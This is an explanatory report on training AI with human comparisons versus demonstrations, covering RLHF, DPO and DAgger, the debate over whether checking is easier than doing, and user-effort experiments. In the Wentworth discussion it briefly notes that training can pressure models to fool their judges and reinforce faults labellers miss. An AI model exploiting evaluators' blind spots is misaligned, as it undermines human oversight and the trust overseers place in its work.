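# Preference-based and action-based human feedback: effort, data quality and cost in training learning systems

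## The two kinds of feedback and how systems learn from them

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give a learning system about how it should behave. Engineers use it where nobody can write a rule for good behaviour in advance, as in driving, folding laundry or answering questions. A person can give feedback by supplying the right behaviour, or by comparing existing behaviours and choosing the better one.

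Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft replies to patients, and a patient writes that her new blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy in the mornings. The hospital can ask a doctor to write the reply and train the model on the doctor's text. This is *action-based feedback*, in which the person supplies the behaviour. Or the hospital can have the model produce two drafts and ask the doctor to mark the better one. This is *preference-based feedback*, in which the person says which of two or more candidate behaviours is best. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. They give the usual reason for asking for comparisons, which is that experts often struggle to name the exact best action but find it much easier to compare a pair.

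Whether preference-based or action-based feedback produces the better system for a given cost depends on how easy each is to give, how much information it gives the learner, and how the training works. So even if comparisons are easier to give, they are not necessarily the cheaper way to train a system.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. A *state* is the situation the system faces, such as camera images and joint angles for a robot or the conversation so far for a language model. An *action* is what the system does next. It may be a motor command, a word or a whole reply, depending on how finely the designer divides the task. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state. Researchers write it as π, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. For a language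 model, the policy is the model itself. Running a policy for many steps produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions.

A *reward* is a number that measures how good an action was in a given state. The *reward-to-go*, written Q, is the total reward expected from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. Braking, for example, can have a low reward because it delays the driver, but a high reward-to-go because it may prevent a crash ten seconds later. In the tasks this report covers, nobody has a formula for the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this setting as one where the learner can only query a person, whose answers give indirect hints about the reward.

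### Supplying the behaviour

A *demonstration* is a whole example of the task done by a person, such as a driven route or a written answer. Teams usually collect demonstrations before training starts. For *PACER* (2026), a study of robots that take computers apart, operators gave 710 demonstrations by steering the robot by remote control. There were 130 each for the processor, the graphics card and the fan, and 160 each for the memory and a connector block.

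*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations by supervised learning. Each recorded state becomes an input, and the person's action in that state becomes the right answer. With D for the set of recorded pairs and θ for the adjustable parameters of the policy, training minimises

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

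The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to what the person did. Other measures of mismatch can replace the logarithm. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form as a sum of any chosen loss over the states in the teacher's trajectories.

Applied to a language model, the same procedure goes by the name *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The state is the prompt x plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. For an answer y the loss becomes

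$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

so a written answer supplies one action label per token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant model, began this way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers they wrote, for a training set of about 13,000 prompts.

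A cloned policy has examples only for states that the person's own behaviour led to. One small error can carry it into a state the person never visited, where it has nothing to copy, and more errors follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a different way of collecting labels. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs as follows:

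1. The expert does the task, and behavioural cloning produces a starting policy.
2. The current policy runs, and the system records the states it reaches.
3. The expert names the right action for each of those states.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, training starts again on the whole set, and the loop returns to step 2.

While the system gathers states in step 2, the expert may make some of the decisions. In round i the executed policy is a mixture,

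$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i,$$

where π* is the expert, π̂ᵢ the learner, and βᵢ the share of decisions the expert makes. The share falls over the rounds. Mixing keeps a poor early policy from wandering into states that a better one would never see, though Ross and colleagues found that dropping the expert's share to zero after the first round often worked best. Whoever acts, the recorded label is always the expert's action. Besides its practical appeal, the method has better worst-case guarantees than cloning.

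The expert can be a language model instead of a human. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) use a stronger model as the expert to train small language models to repair software. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the small model or the stronger one acts, and the stronger model labels the turn either way.

Step 3 is awkward for human labellers. A driver whose steering wheel has no effect on the car can't feel what a turn would have done. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that labelling without full control reduces safety and probably degrades the labels, because people perceive the controls as lagging. In its variant, the human takes control of the vehicle.

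A takeover of this kind is a *correction*, in which the person sees the learner's behaviour and supplies a better one. Corrections suit robots partly because a failure can leave the machine in a position from which it cannot continue its original plan, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues note in *Physical AI* (2026). In *PACER*, the robot made 350 attempts alone after its initial training. When an attempt failed or nearly failed, an operator immediately took over from that state, except in unsafe or doubtful cases. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) combine such takeovers with ordinary demonstrations and the robot's unaided attempts, which are labelled only by outcome.

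A person can also correct a system without taking over. For example, they may push a robot's arm aside. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats the push as moving one point of the planned path, with the rest of the path bending smoothly to follow. Similarly, the doctor can edit the model's draft. Any such correction also implies a comparison, since the person evidently thinks the new version is better than the old one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trains on corrections as pairs in which the corrected segment is preferred.

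### Choosing between behaviours

Comparisons vary in how much behaviour the person judges at once. The smallest are between single actions. In the setting of Sekhari and colleagues, the learner reaches a state and proposes two actions, and the expert picks one. They assume that the expert tends to favour the action with the higher reward-to-go *under the expert's own policy*, so even this choice requires a prediction. To say whether braking is better than swerving, a person has to judge what would happen next, and is assumed to do so as if they would be driving from then on.

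Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead showed people pairs of video clips, each with one to two seconds of behaviour from a simulated robot or an Atari game. People could choose a clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. The clips generally began from different states, so a person might have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one that was still getting up.

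For language models, people usually judge whole answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

People can also rate a single behaviour on a scale or comment on it in free text. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) counts both as feedback, alongside rankings. A rating alone does not supply a behaviour or show which of two is preferred, but a comment may do either, depending on what the person writes.

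### From comparisons to a reward model

A comparison does not tell the policy what to do, so behavioural cloning cannot use it directly. The standard solution is to suppose that every behaviour has a hidden score and that people tend to choose the higher one. The *Bradley-Terry model* makes this precise. The chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

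$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 95. Chess ratings use the same idea. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities. The score of a clip or trajectory is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

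A *reward model* is a learned function that scores behaviour, here a neural network with parameters φ. Fitting it means choosing φ so that the comparisons people actually made come out as probable as possible. For a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, training minimises

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Researchers adjust this method in practice. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because the plain formula implies that people stop making errors when one clip is far better than the other, whereas in fact they still make some. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs together, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt as a single unit.

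*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then uses the reward model in place of the missing reward. In the InstructGPT version it has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on written answers produces a starting model.
2. Mostly that model generates the answers, people rank them, and the rankings train a reward model. The reward model is itself a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number.
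3. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People label nothing in the third stage, for which Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts. The core of its objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

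The reference policy π_ref is the model from the first stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's answers have drifted from the reference policy's, and β (a different quantity from DAgger's βᵢ) sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards unusual answers that the reward model scores highly but no person would choose, because the reward model has learned only from more usual answers.

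Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, human comparisons and reward-model updates at the same time instead of in stages. The policy was trained against the current reward model while people compared clips of its behaviour, and their answers were used to keep updating the reward model.

### Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form:

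$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, which is why nobody uses the formula directly. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

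The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The troublesome term β log Z(x) is identical for both answers, and it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write ρ(y) for the ratio π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), which shows how far training has raised or lowered the probability of answer y. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big].$$

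Suppose β is 1. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins is 50 per cent. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the prediction rises to 80 per cent. Each training step raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the other's, and the step is larger the more the policy still has the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

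The procedure is to sample two answers per prompt from the reference model, have people choose between them, and minimise the loss on the resulting fixed dataset. Where Rafailov and colleagues had comparisons but no fine-tuned model to serve as the reference, they made one by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, using them as demonstrations. *Preference fine-tuning* is the general term for training a language model on comparisons, with or without a separate reward model.

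A similar formula works outside language. For whole trajectories, *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the policy's probabilities for each action along the way and sets

$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \big(\pi_\theta(\tau^-)/\pi_\theta(\tau^+)\big)^{\alpha}},$$

where τ⁺ is the preferred trajectory, τ⁻ the rejected one, and α a positive constant. This is what the DPO expression becomes when the reference policy gives both candidates the same probability.

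### Where the candidates come from

All of these methods for comparisons need something to compare. Jeon and colleagues offer a tidy way to see what that implies. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C, where better options are more likely choices. Leaving out a coefficient for how reliably people choose, the rule is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{r(c')}}.$$

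In a comparison, C contains the two behaviours on the screen, and the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have produced. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) likewise classes a pairwise comparison as a binary choice and a demonstration as a choice from a virtually infinite set.

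If neither draft tells the dizzy patient to have her blood pressure checked, the doctor cannot add that advice by choosing between them, but can by writing the reply. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. A person compares a path over the rug with a path around it. Both paths end at the goal, so the person's answer reveals something about the rug but nothing about the goal.

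In most of this work, the learner generates the candidates that people compare. Christiano and colleagues cut clips from the agent's own behaviour, and Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from the reference model. When the policy is weak, people therefore have to choose between weak behaviours. The final policy can still be better, because reinforcement learning can find behaviour that scores higher than anything people compared, and people can then compare the improved policy's output in a new round. But the weakness of the early candidates is probably one reason RLHF for language models usually starts with demonstrations, which produce a model whose drafts are worth comparing.

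DAgger also depends on the learner, but only to supply the states. The expert can name any action, including one the learner would never have tried. Action answers are also easy to convert into comparisons. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues do this by pairing each demonstration with random behaviour and recording the demonstration as the winner. No comparable method converts comparisons into action answers, because "A is better than B" does not reveal the best action unless A and B were the only options.

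A person giving a demonstration chooses from a wide set of options, but nobody observes that set, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. The learner therefore has to assume what the person could have done, and the assumption may be wrong. For example, an operator may steer a robot arm along a slow, roundabout path because that path is better, or because the joystick allowed no other.

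## Arguments that comparing is easier than prescribing

People who hold that comparing is easier than prescribing give four reasons. A comparison has only two answers, while an action may be one of thousands. Some actions are physically hard for a person to give. A comparison needs no absolute standard of quality. People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. The last reason is the most debated. Each reason applies to a different range of tasks, and only experiments can show how much effort people save by comparing.

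### Two answers instead of thousands

A doctor choosing between two drafts has less to search through than one who has to choose every word of a reply.

The number of possible actions is a poor guide to how hard it is to name one, because people rarely search through them all. An experienced driver approaching a bend turns the wheel without considering each angle. Comparing also takes more reading or watching than naming an action, because the person has to understand two behaviours as well as the situation.

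Choosing from fewer answers can also mean answering more questions. Suppose a steering wheel has 32 settings and the driver knows the right one. Naming it takes one answer. Finding it by a knockout tournament takes 31 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one setting. If settings always get worse with distance from the best one, five comparisons are enough, because comparing the two neighbouring settings in the middle of the remaining range shows which half contains the best one. Even then, the driver saves work only if a comparison takes less than a fifth of the effort of naming the setting.

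### Actions that people cannot physically give

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. To demonstrate walking, a person might have to set the force at every joint many times a second, but the same person can easily watch two attempts and say which looks more like walking. They used such comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The argument is strong for robots like this because demonstrations may be impractical to collect.

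The argument that people can judge behavior they cannot produce applies to fewer robots than one might expect. The operators in *PACER* managed with remote control, and people can correct some robot arms by pushing them. The argument does not apply to language models, since anyone who can judge a written answer can usually type one. Video also may not show how much force a robot applies. Two videos of a gripper lifting a processor can look identical even if one grip is tight enough to bend the pins. An operator might feel the excess force through controls that transmit it.

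### No absolute standard

A rating of seven out of ten is useful only if the rater applies a consistent scale. One doctor may give a seven where another gives a five, and the same doctor may become stricter during an afternoon. A comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't require a scale. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the related point that reward functions are hard to design partly because users have only an implicit understanding of what they want.

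Both points are arguments against ratings and hand-written reward functions, not against action-based feedback, because a doctor who writes a reply needs neither a scale nor a formula. Comparing also still requires some standards. If one draft is kinder and the other is clearer about the dose, the doctor has to decide how much each quality matters.

### Recognising good work without being able to produce it

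In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, put the remaining argument in its most general form, that evaluation is easier than generation. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, that shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and that employers judge their staff in much less time than the jobs take.

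His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy, because reviewers can share a blind spot. Still, the reviews provide some information for roughly a hundredth of the effort of writing the paper.

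*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) applies the principle to software. If a language model writes an entire code base, a person reading it will probably miss subtle bugs. If a second model then flags a particular line and provides an input on which it fails, the person can confirm the bug by tracing that input through the line, which is much easier than finding the bug unaided.

This shows that people can check a specific claim about a piece of work more easily than they can discover it, but not that they can easily choose between two code bases. Leike brings in the second model because people cannot reliably evaluate the code on their own. Unaided judges miss a lot even in small tasks. According to Leike's 2022 essay, people found 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when OpenAI gave them model-written critiques.

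In the talk, Leike also proposes measuring how well people detect flaws by planting a flaw in an answer and showing the judge either the original or the altered version. The judge sees only one because the task would be quite easy with both. Two texts that are identical except in one place are the best case for comparison, since the judge can see where to look. Two drafts that a model generates separately may differ in every sentence, in which case the differences don't help the judge locate a flaw.

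Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking is easier than doing for some tasks but not others. He begins with sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

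Preparation can make checking cheaper, as Wei notes. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases does much the same for a program. He argues that AI systems learn a task more easily the more checkable it is, and lists five properties that help:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
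- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Solutions can differ by degrees, so that it is easy to rank them.

But where people agree on the answer and an answer key or test exists, a computer can check solutions, and there is little reason to ask a person to compare them. Teams want human comparisons mostly for tasks like the reply to the dizzy patient, where good doctors may disagree and there is no key. Wei's most favourable cases therefore give only limited support to preference-based feedback. Preparation also shifts some of the work to whoever writes the tests, since that person has to understand the task well enough to write them.

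### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from a biased selection of problems. The usual formal support for this intuition is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly, so the conjecture means that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Most computer scientists believe this, and Wentworth does not dispute it. He argues that the conjecture cannot show that checking is easier in general, because it concerns only problems that are easy to check.

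His example of a case where the order reverses is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but no general method can check whether an arbitrary program stops. If someone had a checker that was always right, they could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the prediction was "stops", and stop if the prediction was "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

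Several replies to Wentworth's post point out that a judge does not have to deal with arbitrary programs. A program with no loops or recursion clearly stops, and the judge can reject any program that is less clear. The judge can also demand evidence. For example, anyone can make a large semiprime by multiplying two primes, but checking that a large number supplied by someone else is a semiprime may require factoring it, which can be extremely slow. If the maker also supplies the two primes, the check is quick.

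These replies are convincing for a manager who can refuse work. They apply less well to preference-based feedback, because a labeller usually has to choose between two drafts as they stand, without proof. Christiano and colleagues did let people decline to choose, but their method did not penalise behaviour that nobody could judge.

According to another reply under the post, checking an answer to a yes-or-no question need never be harder than solving it, because a judge can always work out the answer independently and see whether it matches. This does not extend to open-ended work. After writing her own reply to the patient, the doctor still does not know whether a different reply is just as good.

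The discussion then turned to work designed to fool the judge. Defenders of the objection argued that peer review looks easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under those conditions either, and that a reasonable chance of catching faults is enough for delegating work. A security hole in a program is also easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, much as in Leike's example. But a commenter noted that confirming faults one by one never establishes that none are left. Training can unintentionally create pressure to fool the judge, because reinforcement learning can also reinforce faults that the labellers overlooked.

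Wentworth later extended the objection to ordinary shopping. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find faults that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. He had already tested one example in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), by adding a second hose, made of cardboard, to a portable air conditioner. He had predicted that this would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures by at least 50 per cent, but the difference increased by 10 per cent with the fan on low and 19 per cent with it on high.

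However, the room stayed 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off. Relative to that baseline, the unit on high cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. The second analysis is probably closer to the hose's real effect, but Wentworth acknowledges that he chose it after his prediction had failed. A commenter added that the unit had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature even with one hose. The test is therefore weak evidence about products in general, but it does illustrate how a buyer can easily check comfort while overlooking efficiency.

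A reply to the 2024 essay argues that unnoticed faults show that checking is hard, but the principle is only that checking is easier than making, and a person who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would do far worse at building one. That seems right about refrigerators, but in training, the alternative to comparison is often to have an expert do the task. Another comment under the essay suggests that an expert might prefer this because people who produce something can stay within the part of the subject they understand, while people who judge have to deal with whatever they receive. For example, a doctor writing her own answer can mention only drugs she knows well, but a model's draft may mention one she has to look up.

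### When comparing is the easier task

The argument holds best when the outputs are short, their flaws are visible, and the judge can foresee what each would lead to. Length matters because a judge may have to check every part of both outputs. If two reports each contain 200 factual claims, a judge may have to find the sources and check all 400 claims to decide which report has fewer errors. Someone writing one of the reports can check its 200 claims along the way, with the sources already at hand.

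Flaws can be hard to find even in a short output. Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim. Buyers cannot tell without laboratory equipment, so poor products stay on the market. He also leaves open whether checking a program is easier than writing it when running the program first would be unsafe. In that case, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

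Foresight matters most when people compare single actions. Predicting what would follow from braking or swerving, for example, takes much of the knowledge needed to drive. A programmer in the discussion of Wentworth's essay describes the same difficulty. He gets lost when a colleague carries out the next step of his plan, and would rather have done it himself, but he can review a completed change much faster than he could have built it.

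These conditions therefore conflict, because a short piece of behaviour is quick to inspect but may leave the judge guessing about its consequences, while a finished piece of work shows more of its consequences but takes longer to inspect. Comparison is easiest when the behaviour is short and its outcome is clear, as with a backflip, which takes a second or two and visibly succeeds or fails.

How well people can evaluate work also depends on the subject. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people have a good record when they can run experiments or check proofs, but a weaker one in fields such as philosophy and forecasting the long-term future, where they can only think and argue, and disagreements persist. Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports a similar difficulty in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). People could still read and understand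 what models produced, but his team had spent much of 2025 working on hard tasks without clear criteria and had made little progress.

Carlsmith also gives the extreme case of a huge team of ordinary crowd workers, who would struggle to evaluate a new piece of string theory even if someone divided the job into small parts and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. Giving the team two papers and asking which is better would hardly help, because they would need to follow both arguments, know the earlier results each depends on, and notice what each leaves out. A physicist could compare the papers without having come up with the original idea in either, but would still need most of the knowledge that went into writing one.

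## Experiments on the effort of comparing, scoring and acting

Researchers can test whether comparing is easier than prescribing by having people do both, but only a few experiments do so directly. Others test comparing against scoring, in which people give each item a number.

### How researchers measure effort

The usual questionnaire is the *NASA-TLX* (task load index), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate how mentally and physically demanding it was, how rushed and frustrated they felt, how hard they worked and how well they think they did. Researchers often put the six ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and average them, with higher numbers meaning more work. The average can mislead because it hides the kind of effort involved. Lifting boxes and doing mental arithmetic might both average 40, and only the separate physical and mental ratings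 would distinguish them.

Response time is the time between a question appearing and the person submitting an answer. It is easy to record and close to what an employer pays for, but a slow answer does not always mean the question was hard. Two 20-second videos shown one after the other take 40 seconds to watch, even if the choice between them is obvious.

Researchers can also measure *cognitive load*, the share of a person's working memory that a task takes up, by adding a small second task. For example, people might press a key whenever a circle on the screen turns pink. Someone whose main task leaves little working memory free should react later, so slow reactions suggest a high load. This method doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own effort, but reactions can be slow for other reasons. A person who is steering with the keyboard may notice the circle at once and still press the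 key late because their fingers are busy.

### Comparing against scoring

Psychologists were using comparisons as a measuring tool long before machine learning existed. In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model for measuring things that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes. He assumed that each item has a fixed position on a hidden scale, but that a person's impression of it varies from moment to moment along a bell-shaped curve. The person chooses whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. In the simplest version of the model, impressions of every item vary independently and by the same amount, and the chance of choosing A over B is

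$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_A - w_B}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here w is an item's position on the scale, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A is one σ above B, people choose A 84 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model replaces Φ with a logistic curve. In both models, inconsistent answers are useful because the share of people who choose A indicates how far apart the two items are.

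Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people compare more accurately than they score. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 participants randomly assigned to one of two versions. In the scoring version, participants entered a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph. In the comparing version, they saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value.

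Shah and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons so that they could measure both versions in the same way. Estimating one distance at 900 miles and the next at 700, for example, counted as choosing the first, and a tie counted as half an error. Five of the tasks had true answers. For the other two, taglines and search results, the error is the rate at which people disagreed with one another. The times are medians for the whole task.

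| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
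| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time than scoring in all seven tasks. The difference in errors was largest for distances between cities, where the error rate was 17 per cent for comparing and 46 per cent for scoring. Comparing the distances took people 84 seconds, and estimating them in miles took 305. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent, so the estimates were little better than chance at putting the distances in order. Shah and colleagues conclude that people must not compare two items by privately scoring each and picking the higher score, because asking for the scores would then lose nothing. For example, someone may be sure that Lisbon is farther from Moscow than Paris is from Rome without having any idea of either distance.

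The saving in time is less clear than it appears in the table. If each item appeared in only one pair, people who compared items gave half as many answers as people who scored them. On that assumption, a comparison of two distances took about 10 seconds and a score about 19. But one comparison took about as long as one score for circles, ages and piano notes, and longer for taglines (roughly 50 seconds against 34). In the spelling task, people who compared paragraphs finished in about a quarter of the time but were wrong 40 per cent of the time, so they probably skimmed the text instead of counting mistakes.

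Fewer errors per answer do not settle which type to collect, because a score can carry more detail than a choice between two items. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each type of answer can recover the true values of d items from n answers. They spread the answers evenly over the items or pairs, and assumed the best possible method of estimation and the least favourable true values. The average squared error per item is then

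$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

The standard deviation of the noise is σ_c for a score and σ_o for a comparison. If every true value is within B of the average, κ is defined as Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), which is at most 1/4. With a σ_c of 2 points, 1,000 scores across 10 items give an average squared error of 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2 points per item.

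Error grows with the number of items and shrinks with the number of answers in the same way for scores and comparisons, so the better choice depends on how noisy each type of answer is. Scores give less error unless they are considerably noisier than comparisons. To choose between them, a practitioner can collect a few answers of both types on items whose true values are known, estimate the two noise levels, and use comparisons if they are sufficiently less noisy than scores.

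The theorem is vague about how low the noise in comparisons must be. Since κ is at most a quarter, the upper limit for comparisons is at least 80 times dσ_o²/n, so the theorem guarantees that comparisons give better estimates only when σ_c is at least nine times σ_o. The two limits are far apart, so comparisons may well be better at a much smaller ratio. When Shah and colleagues fitted the models to their own seven tasks, comparisons gave better estimates where their noise was low. The formulas also hold the number of answers fixed. If people can make two comparisons in the time it takes to give one score, n doubles for comparisons with the same labour, and their squared error halves.

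None of this tests comparing against acting, because in both versions people judged items that already existed.

### Comparing against demonstrating

Researchers often assume that comparing is easier than acting without testing it. Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, for example, start from the premise that searching for the best of many labels can be prohibitive for a person, while comparing two is often much easier. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, ran the most direct test of the assumption. They compared four types of question in two tasks, a lunar-lander game and image captioning:

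| Name in the study | In the game | In captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander | Type a one-word caption |
| Categorizing | Give one video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a video with a slider | Mark the parts of the image that best justify a caption |

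This report refers to "Showing" as demonstration and "Sorting" as pairwise comparison. In the game, players used four keyboard controls to try to land a spacecraft upright between two flags. Half of the videos ended in a successful landing. In the other task, people judged captions produced by an image-recognition model.

The researchers recruited paid participants online and collected complete data from 144, 72 for each task. Everyone answered five questions of each type, and the order of the types varied so that practice and fatigue would not favour any of them. While answering, participants watched for the circle that turned pink. They rated their confidence after every question, and their mental effort and frustration after each set of five. At the end they ranked the four types.

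In the game, comparing took significantly longer than demonstrating, and people were less confident in their comparisons than in their own flights. Neither their ratings of mental effort nor their reactions to the circle differed significantly between the two. Demonstrating ranked first overall, followed by comparing, thumbs and marking.

Comparing did slightly better in the captioning task. Typing a word took about as long as choosing between two words and felt about as hard. People were again more confident when they supplied the answer themselves, but this time they ranked thumbs first and comparing above typing. So people do not necessarily prefer the type of question they answer most confidently.

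Koppol and colleagues had expected the opposite pattern, because they thought more possible answers would mean more load. A demonstration has by far the most possible answers. With four controls, a flight of 100 steps could go in 4¹⁰⁰ ways. They report that neither task supported the belief that comparing and marking are more user-friendly because they require fewer inputs. They attribute this to people taking shortcuts. Players do not think through every possible flight, and people captioning a photograph of a sheep do not consider every word they know.

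#### Ratings and reactions that disagree

Reaction times on the second task did not match how hard people rated the feedback. Captioning participants rated marking parts of an image the hardest of the four types and spent the longest on it, but they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. In the game, people reacted significantly more slowly when flying than when giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although they did not rate flying as significantly harder.

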